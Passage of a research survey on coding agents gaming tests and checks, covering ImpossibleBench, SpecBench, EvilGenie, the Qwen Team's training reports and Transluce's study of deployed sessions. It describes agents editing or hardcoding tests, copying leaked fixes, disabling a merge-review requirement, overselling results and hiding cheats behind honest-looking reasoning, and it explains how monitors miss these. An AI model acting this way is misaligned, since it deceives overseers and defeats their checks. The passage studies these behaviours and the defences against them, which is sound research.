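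An agent can also copy its code from the specification. If the overseer defines the right answer with a slow program in the specification, the agent may be able to call that program and return its result. The proof would be valid and the answers right, but the agent would have done no useful work. Dafny and Verus let overseers mark such definitions as usable only in proofs. Bursuc and colleagues describe this as a partial solution because an agent can still rewrite the definition as ordinary code.

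Finally, the checker is itself software and can have bugs. A Dafny proof is only reliable if the checker and the Z3 solver are correct, and the finished program also depends on the compiler being correct. An overseer who can't judge the agent's code can independently notice a bug in these tools only by running the program and looking at what it does.

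## Experiments on agents that edit tests or special-case them

An agent has few ways to cheat a proof checker with the usual defences but more ways to cheat tests, especially if it can read or change them. Pass rates don't measure this cheating, because a program that games the tests also passes them. Researchers have therefore set up experiments in which they know the right answer or where the shortcut is, so they can count how often agents cheat.

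### Tests that contradict the task

Researchers can catch gaming by giving the agent a test that no correct program can pass. For example, the agent might be asked to write a function that identifies leap years, with one test that requires it to return true for 1900, which was not a leap year. To pass, the agent has to change the test, make an exception for 1900, or knowingly write the wrong rule.

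In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a language model to alter the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming-contest problems so that a correct solution would fail. The model either changed one expected answer or added a test that contradicted an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the benchmark's reference patch or the unchanged code could pass. They told the agents never to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, but the agents could still open and edit the test files.

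GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed expected answer in the tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with the same kind of change. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. Claude models mostly passed by editing the tests. OpenAI's models also special-cased the tests, redefined what counts as equal, or made the program return a different answer the second time a test called it. More capable models generally gamed the tests more, although newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

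Nearly every pass in this design violates the task, so violations are easy to count. The exceptions seem to be programs flexible enough to satisfy a test the agent never saw. But the design doesn't measure how often agents game tests they could pass honestly.

The altered tests also closely resemble a weaker overseer's honest mistakes, such as a test written by someone who thinks 1900 was a leap year. Training an agent on such tests rewards the behaviour that Zhong and colleagues count as cheating.

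### Comparing visible and hidden tests

Researchers can also leave the task solvable and hide some of the tests. They then measure how much the pass rate of the agent's program differs between the visible and hidden tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 large programming tasks, each with visible and hidden tests. The tasks range from a program that reads a common data format, with a reference implementation of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might do both in one query.

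The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference implementation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Individual runs varied widely around this trend.

In the clearest case of special-casing, an agent tasked with writing a C compiler stored the expected results of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, and training an agent on those scores would also encourage special-casing.

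Giving an agent more attempts doesn't reliably close the gap between improvement on the visible measure and improvement in realistic use. In an earlier study by the same team, agents tried to speed up programs for graphics processors. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure but not in realistic use rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100.

### Honest mistakes in the gap

Zhao and colleagues use "reward hacking" for the whole gap between visible and hidden test results, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined. Because of such failures, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

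They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a separate public suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The public suite had not exposed this fault because it contained only valid programs. Accepting invalid programs is a real fault, but it is poor evidence that the agent was gaming the tests.

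In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tried to separate honest mistakes from gaming. They gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems and let them read and edit the test files. For each problem, they held back 30% of the tests, up to ten, and people reviewed any suspicious program.

On the 145 problems with fair tests, nine programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Only two contained stored answers. Four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed just one hidden test. The other three used a partial method, such as solving small inputs properly and guessing on large ones.

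Three more programs with partial methods passed both the visible and hidden tests, because the two sets came from the same suite and missed the same faults. GPT-5 did better by reading the code. On these problems it wrongly reported gaming once and caught every case the researchers knew of, but there were only a few cases and the programs were short.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes an unearned pass from proven reward hacking. Training rewards both equally, so the difference matters mainly when someone decides whether to trust the agent. Adding a test may be enough if the agent overlooked a case, but an agent that stores answers can also store the answer to the new test.

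Zhao and colleagues expanded the visible suite with tests that combined features. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked an incentive to. The added tests didn't help when the agent couldn't write the program they described. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

### Leaving a shortcut in view

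A third approach is to plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put the solution and the grading tests for 89 programming tasks in a folder that the agent could open. Software recorded every time the agent accessed these files. The researchers then varied a warning in the instructions:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
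|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files. Roth and colleagues treat these as lower bounds on gaming because an agent might have found another shortcut that nobody was monitoring.

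The figures for runs without a warning could also overstate cheating, because a notice in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without it, which an employer might not call cheating. In the runs with the general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, so many agents probably found the files while looking around rather than turning to them as a last resort.

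Existing benchmarks also contain shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three leading models to pass benchmark tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), even though they couldn't see the code that checked their work. This measures how many checks an agent can beat when it tries, but gives little evidence of how often agents try without encouragement.

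### Why the rates differ so much

Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on the other two gaming benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models gamed 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks they attempted and at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but gamed ImpossibleBench the least.

A single gaming rate for a model therefore means little. An agent could honestly pass nearly all of the EvilGenie problems but none of the impossible tasks. Reading a file that someone left in the open is a different act, and an agent may do it without intending to cheat.

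The effect of difficulty also depends on the experiment's design. Roth and colleagues found more gaming on tasks that took longer to solve, while Zhong and colleagues found more on easier tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, an agent still has to satisfy all the ordinary tests before gaming the faulty one, which is hard if it doesn't understand the software, whereas an agent can copy a planted solution without that understanding.

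Capability has no consistent effect either. Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, probably because they were better at making features work together. Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend over time across all the models they tried. Anthropic's reasoning models gamed less as they improved, but Gabor and colleagues point out that the gaming may have moved to problems harder than the ones they used.

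### Is the agent just following instructions?

Gabor and colleagues object to *ImpossibleBench* on the grounds that a developer who says "make the tests pass" might want exactly that, even if a test is wrong. Many agents in the benchmark corrected a faulty test, which broke an explicit rule but is arguably what a good engineer would do.

Zhong and colleagues' comparison of instructions supports part of the objection. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 gamed more than 85% of the tasks when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The rate stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the request to pass the tests, so the request wasn't the cause. The rate fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3 when the researchers told the models to stop and explain any faulty test.

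On real software, clearer instructions helped much less. The stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate on contradictory tests only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task by asking for human help lowered it to 9%. The same option lowered o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* accidentally had unfair tests, such as a test that accepts only one of several valid answers. The three agents stored answers on four, three and two of these problems. On the fair problems, they did so at most 2.1% of the time.

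Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, used the same nine problems to test whether agents would report a broken test if they had a proper way to do it. Eight models each tried every problem five times under each of five conditions:

| What the agent received | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| No extra help or instructions | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to game the tests | 16.9% |
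| A tool for reporting faulty tests | 15.0% |
| A written policy against gaming | 9.7% |
| The reporting tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped gaming entirely. The remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. The share of problems solved didn't fall.

Some of what Gomez counts as gaming looks like agents fixing faulty tests. Across the four conditions other than the brief instruction, agents changed the test files in 95 runs, and in 70 of those they also submitted a correct program. But the agents could always have mentioned a faulty test in their final answer, and confusion about the task doesn't explain why they often didn't. They expressed a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of all runs, but in only 12% of final answers.

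The experiment used only nine problems, and Gomez left out models that rarely gamed them. The tool's instructions also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming, so the benefit may come partly from that advice.

The reports may be the most useful result for a weaker overseer, since 153 of the 154 named the real fault. Such an overseer could easily check a complaint about the 1900 test, but would find it much harder to check a claim that a test rejects a valid solution to a difficult scheduling problem. Gomez also didn't train the agents. In training, an agent gets no reward for honestly reporting a faulty test unless the overseer rewards reporting, and an agent rewarded for reports could learn to call hard tasks broken.

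### How a rare trick takes over in training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how models learn to tamper. The model plays an arithmetic game in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 13 from 2, 3 and 7 with 2 × 3 + 7. It can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. The researchers keep the original problem, so they always know whether the model solved it.

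The researchers first trained eight models directly on the test result, and only two learned to cheat. Next, they had models imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before the same training. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Two models that hadn't cheated before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then cheated on more than 96% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever cheated.

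A simple example shows how such a rare habit can spread. Suppose one of eight attempts changes the test and passes, while the other seven try to solve the problem and two succeed. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.375. The tampering attempt scores 0.625 above that average. The seven honest attempts average about 0.286, which is 0.089 below it. An honest success earns as much as tampering, but honest attempts earn less on average because changing the test works every time. Egashira and colleagues' models abandoned arithmetic for "python" answers under the same kind of pressure.

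The habit also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's programs that passed the visible tests, the share judged to be gaming them rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. The model had learned to change test files, but here it hardcoded answers to the visible tests. A language model judged which programs were gaming the tests, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

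Khalifa and colleagues reduced the cheating by lowering the reward for it. In their game, a program can detect cheating without access to the right answers, by checking whether the protected parts of the files have changed. A strict instruction not to modify the tests stopped the cheating, but the model then stopped solving problems altogether.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compares ways to reduce reward hacking in Qwen3-4B. In the paper's coding environment, the model's program could replace the function that ran the tests. The model almost never did this at first. After 200 training steps, it gamed the tests on about 79% of new problems, while a model trained without the loophole did so on almost none.

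The best remedies kept gaming low and let the model learn to program about as well as it did without the loophole. But results varied between runs and depended on how well a monitor recognised gaming. Penalising gaming worked very well when the monitor used the real tests to identify every false pass. When the researchers made that monitor wrong 10% of the time, gaming became dominant in one of the runs. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, involves telling the model during training that gaming is acceptable, in the hope that it won't game without that instruction. This worked in some runs and failed in others.

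### What a weaker overseer can prevent

An overseer can prevent much test tampering without understanding the task, because the same precautions work for a leap-year function and a compiler. In *ImpossibleBench*, making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing them and largely preserved honest performance. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. During training, an overseer can run the tests where the agent can't alter them, as the Li²SAO pipeline does by restoring protected files before grading.

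Making the test files read-only doesn't prevent special-casing, because the agent can still see the expected answers. Hiding some tests from the agent exposes hard-coded answers, but not mistakes in cases the test writer never thought of. This is why the partial solutions passed Gabor and colleagues' hidden tests.

The overseer needs different tests to catch those programs. Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests exposed failures because the people who wrote them knew how the features should work together, and they had a reference implementation to confirm that every test could be passed. A weaker overseer may have neither that knowledge nor a reference implementation.

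Reading the code can reveal some special-casing without further tests, but this gets harder on larger programs. Zhong and colleagues' language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on real software. In one case they missed, an agent was supposed to write a Django patch that stopped using outdated setting names. It instead made the old name take priority to pass the faulty test, and described this as backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this explanation, which a reader could reject only by noticing that the patch did the opposite of what the task asked.

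## Reports from real training runs and deployed agents

In most experiments on gaming, researchers planted the shortcut or broke a test on purpose. Developers see what agents do on ordinary training tasks without these deliberate flaws. Their reports are closer to real use but harder to check, because outsiders can't inspect the model or the tasks, and the developer decides what counts as cheating.

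The most detailed report is *The Verification Horizon*, in which Alibaba's Qwen Team describes training its models on tasks from merged GitHub changes. The developers who wrote the tests for these tasks had a working fix, so an overseer with worse tests should expect at least as much trouble as the team had.

### Checking that the tests match the task

The Qwen Team's tasks had all passed the usual check that the tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it, but many were unfair. One task's entire description was "do-while loop", and its tests also required support for an unrelated operator. Another referred the reader to a private Slack channel. A third asked for a fix to a package that wouldn't load without an optional library, but its tests checked plasma-physics calculations. A fourth required the program's message to reproduce the original developer's spelling mistake.

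To find such tasks, the team built a judge, a language model that can read the project's files and run commands. It decides whether the description is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. Whether the tests match was harder to judge. On that question, showing the judge the correct patch raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 78.7 to 81.2, because recall rose more than precision fell. Its F1 score on whether the description was clear fell slightly.

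An overseer without a solution may be able to get the same benefit by collecting more verdicts. In a separate comparison without the patch, taking the majority of five verdicts instead of three also raised recall by about eight points and hardly changed precision. Both results are uncertain because the recall figures are all multiples of 1/47, so each gain probably comes from just four tasks.

A version of Qwen-Turbo trained on the tasks that the judge approved did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained on unfiltered tasks, but about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The judge also found far more bad tasks among those the agent had never solved, which is some reason to suspect a test that every attempt fails.

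### Suspicious behaviour on ordinary tasks

The Qwen Team also used an automated reviewer to look for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour in the commands that Qwen-Turbo ran during its attempts. Of all attempts, 60.0% passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
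| Planning around how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test runner or its settings | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking online for information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Five of the seven shortcuts were associated with below-average pass rates. The team had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. The team interprets the low pass rates as a sign that these precautions made several shortcuts less rewarding.

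But agents may turn to shortcuts when they are stuck. Suppose half the tasks are easy and the agent passes 90% of them honestly. On the hard half, honest attempts pass 10% of the time, but one attempt in five uses a trick that passes 40% of the time. The trick's pass rate is then 13 points below the overall average of 53%, but 30 points above the honest rate on the same tasks. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so training would reinforce the trick. The team's table pools all tasks, so it can't rule this out.

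An agent's edits to test files can also make the grader fail a good patch. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an older grader that couldn't install its hidden tests over a file the agent had edited. Two models lost 44 runs as a result.

The categories are also broad. In the team's example of changing tests, an agent working on Django added a new test file to reproduce the bug, as many careful engineers would. The table therefore counts attempts that looked suspicious, some of which were probably honest.

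Attempts in which the agent retrieved the existing fix are the clearest exception to the low pass rates. In one case, the agent identified the pull request that had solved its task and requested the changes from GitHub. About 5% of all passing attempts involved this kind of retrieval.

### Why better tests don't stop an agent from copying the fix

A patch copied from the project's own fix is normally correct, so it should pass any sound test. Stronger tests can make copying more attractive, because they reject more of the agent's own partial fixes while still accepting the copied one. Copying may not matter to someone who only wants the bug fixed, but rewarding it in training teaches the agent to search for existing answers, and there are none to find for the unsolved tasks where an overseer most needs the agent.

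When a task environment contains the answers, the remedy is to remove them. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that many task environments in SWE-bench Multilingual still contained the project's later history, including the fixes. Eight models attempted the 300 tasks before and after that history was deleted, and no model's pass rate rose. Claude Opus 4.7's fell by 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6 Flash's by 2.0. The tests were the same both times, so an audit of the tests alone would have missed the problem.

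Agents may keep searching for answers that have been removed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) deleted later project history, blocked the network, and gave nine models 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. Gui counted an attempt as cheating if the agent looked for later versions of the project, searched the version-control system's internal storage for deleted changes, or searched the rest of the disk for another copy of the code or the hidden tests. Routine browsing of the project's history and remembering a fix from training didn't count.

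Nearly every model searched in at least one of these ways. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working on a Linux networking bug, reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and rewind it to an earlier date. It looked for leftover changes, tried to reach the official Linux site and searched the computer's package caches before settling on its own plan. GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that FFmpeg's developers had already fixed the bug it was working on and tried to download their fixed version.

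Gui recorded searches by MiniMax M3.1 Flash on nine of the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, but by Kimi K2.7 Code on only one. Claude Opus 4.8 searched on only one of all 20 tasks, a build failure where Gui considers looking through installed packages to be normal engineering. The two tasks on which no model searched were to correct an email address in a copyright notice and to add a media type to an image format, which fits Gui's view that difficulty triggers the searching.

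The agents in Gui's setup could read the code but not change it, which left them few ways to test their own ideas and may have encouraged searching. Gui also puts listing the system's library folders in the most serious category, though a programmer working in C might do this for ordinary reasons. Gui's claim that models learned the habit from training tasks that leaked their answers is plausible, but the experiment didn't train any models.

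### Penalising shortcuts during training

The Qwen Team responded by monitoring what the agent did as well as what it produced. A monitor checks each attempt's commands, network requests and edits against a list of known shortcuts, and training penalises any attempt that matches. Periodically, another agent reviews a sample of attempts and adds new shortcuts to the list.

The team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The averages were:

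| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without using a listed shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed using a listed shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

An overseer who looked only at the total would have chosen the agent that took shortcuts on more than a third of its attempts. *The Verification Horizon* credits the improvement to the monitor and the quality judge together, but only the monitor differed in this comparison.

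The monitor that penalised shortcuts in training also counted them afterwards. If the agent had learned a shortcut that wasn't on the monitor's list, passes that used it would have counted as clean. The fall to 0.56% therefore shows that the agent largely stopped using the shortcuts the team knew about.

The rise in clean passes is also weak evidence that the agent became a better programmer. The team counts an attempt as a failure if the agent looks up the fix, even for a bug it could have solved itself. Without the monitor, the agent passed about 65% of the attempts in which it used no listed shortcut, slightly more than the 61% it passed with the monitor. Those attempts may have been at easier tasks, so the monitored agent could still be the better one. It would be fairer to compare the two agents with every known source of answers removed.

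The Qwen Team cites a March 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI as a precedent for this kind of monitoring. Its title refers to "the risks of promoting obfuscation", which here would mean that an agent penalised for visible shortcuts learns to hide them. The Qwen Team's monitor checks actions, which are harder to disguise than explanations, but an agent could still find actions that nobody has listed.

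### Testing whole programs without a solution

Part of the Qwen Team's work came closer to the situation of an overseer who doesn't have a solution. The task was to build an entire program from a written description. An evaluator agent turned the description into a list of requirements, inspected the code, wrote its own tests and gave a score. The team then compared these scores with results from the original project's tests, which the evaluator was not supposed to rely on.

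The evaluator made mistakes a human reviewer might recognise. At first it often read the code without running it. When told to write tests, it mostly checked one function at a time and missed programs that couldn't start. Sometimes it fixed the agent's bugs before scoring the code, ran the agent's tests instead of writing its own, or argued that a failed test didn't matter. Clearer instructions helped, but an even longer list of rules made the results worse.

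The team tried four models as evaluators on 104 tasks, with up to four programs per task. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at identifying the highest-scoring program, which it did 70% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 55% of the time. But the programs each evaluator accepted as good enough scored only about 0.6 out of 1 on the original tests. Some of that shortfall may come from tests that required details the description didn't specify. Even so, these evaluators were much better at ranking programs than at telling whether one was finished.

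Ranking can still be useful for training. The team used an evaluator to choose about 9,000 programs for another model to imitate, which raised that model's score from 11.4 to 23.5. Training on a random selection of the same size raised it to 21.6, and training on all 19,000 programs raised it to 24.8. The same model wrote and judged the programs, so the result is weak evidence about judging a stronger agent.

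### Does every fixed reward eventually fail?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as an agent improves, so developers have to keep improving the verifier. Two of its training runs support this. In the run without the monitor, the total pass rate could stay high while the clean pass rate fell sharply late in training. In the other, a judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, and the agent learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge that clicked through the pages in a browser avoided this problem.

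These runs show that two particular rewards failed. The team's claim that such failure is inevitable is based on a general argument about optimising an imperfect measure. Testing that claim would require comparing a monitor the team kept updating with one it left unchanged, but the comparison above was between an updated monitor and no monitor. The browser-based judge didn't change during training, and the team reports no sign that the agent learned to exploit it.

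There is also evidence against the strongest form of the claim. In Zhang's experiment with short Python problems, false positives didn't become more common during training. And some checks can't be exploited, such as multiplying two factors to verify a factorization. The agent stops learning from such a reward once it solves every problem, but the overseer can then supply larger numbers to factor.

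The claim is a reasonable warning about software tasks, where tests leave gaps and answers can leak. It is discouraging for a weaker overseer, because someone has to recognise each new trick, and the Qwen Team used another capable model to do that.

### Whether cheating on tests leads to other misbehaviour

Flawed rewards can cause harm beyond bad code and agents that look up answers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also behaved badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

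Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because Anthropic hasn't released the models or the environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute therefore tried to reproduce it with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They used programming-contest problems and left three loopholes open, as Anthropic had. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that compared as equal to anything, or rewrite the test report to say "passed".

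The models had help finding these tricks. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the tricks and prohibited them, but all four models still learned to use them in most runs. In the other, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts about the tricks. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the Olmo run with the highest rate from the second version, the model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials of one test, but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of trials in each of the other three. Two models also became more misaligned from the invented articles alone, before any training on code, an effect Anthropic hadn't seen. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models or a greater variety of tricks might produce a stronger effect. So far, the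 open replication provides much stronger evidence that models learn to exploit such loopholes than that this makes them misbehave elsewhere.

The replication also gives a reason not to rely on an agent's written reasoning. During training, developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. In some runs with this penalty, the model wrote as if it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a cheat. The researchers compared only a few runs, so they don't claim that the penalty caused this.

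### Sessions with real users

People using a deployed agent can react to its work without specifying correctness in advance. The Qwen Team collected conversations between its coding assistant and senior engineers at the company, and a language model labelled about 536,000 exchanges. Excluding each session's opening request, 20.0% of the engineers' replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. The most common complaint was that the code was wrong (57% of negative replies), followed by the assistant misunderstanding the request (21%).

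Training on these reactions raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% when it was trained to imitate the same conversations. This is encouraging because the engineers didn't have to write any tests. But users can complain only about faults they notice, and senior engineers notice more than a weaker overseer would.

Users also depend on what the agent tells them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) reports a study by Transluce, which makes tools for analysing AI agents, of 8,600 real sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff. A language model, Claude Opus 5, read each transcript to look for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling meant giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supported. Monitor evasion meant weakening a check on the agent's work without permission,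 for example by deleting a failing test or skipping a required review.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Transluce's figure of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both groups, it is about 1%. The two groups may have used different models for different kinds of work, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

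A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences. In one session, the agent had to convert a set of integration tests. It deleted one that was failing, noted this in its private reasoning, and told the user it had converted the tests. In another, the project required a reviewer's approval before anyone could merge new code. The agent switched off that requirement, merged its own code, and switched it back on.

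To avoid false alarms, Transluce's researchers revised the judge's instructions after checking a random sample of 100 sessions, and they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict. These precautions probably made the judge miss some severe cases. Transluce also instructed the judge not to treat honest mistakes as severe.

Transluce's judge read what happened in each session but didn't test the finished code, so the study doesn't measure how often agents' work was wrong. For example, the judge would have found nothing wrong if an agent had written a leap-year function that checked only for divisibility by 4, run the user's three tests and truthfully reported that they passed.
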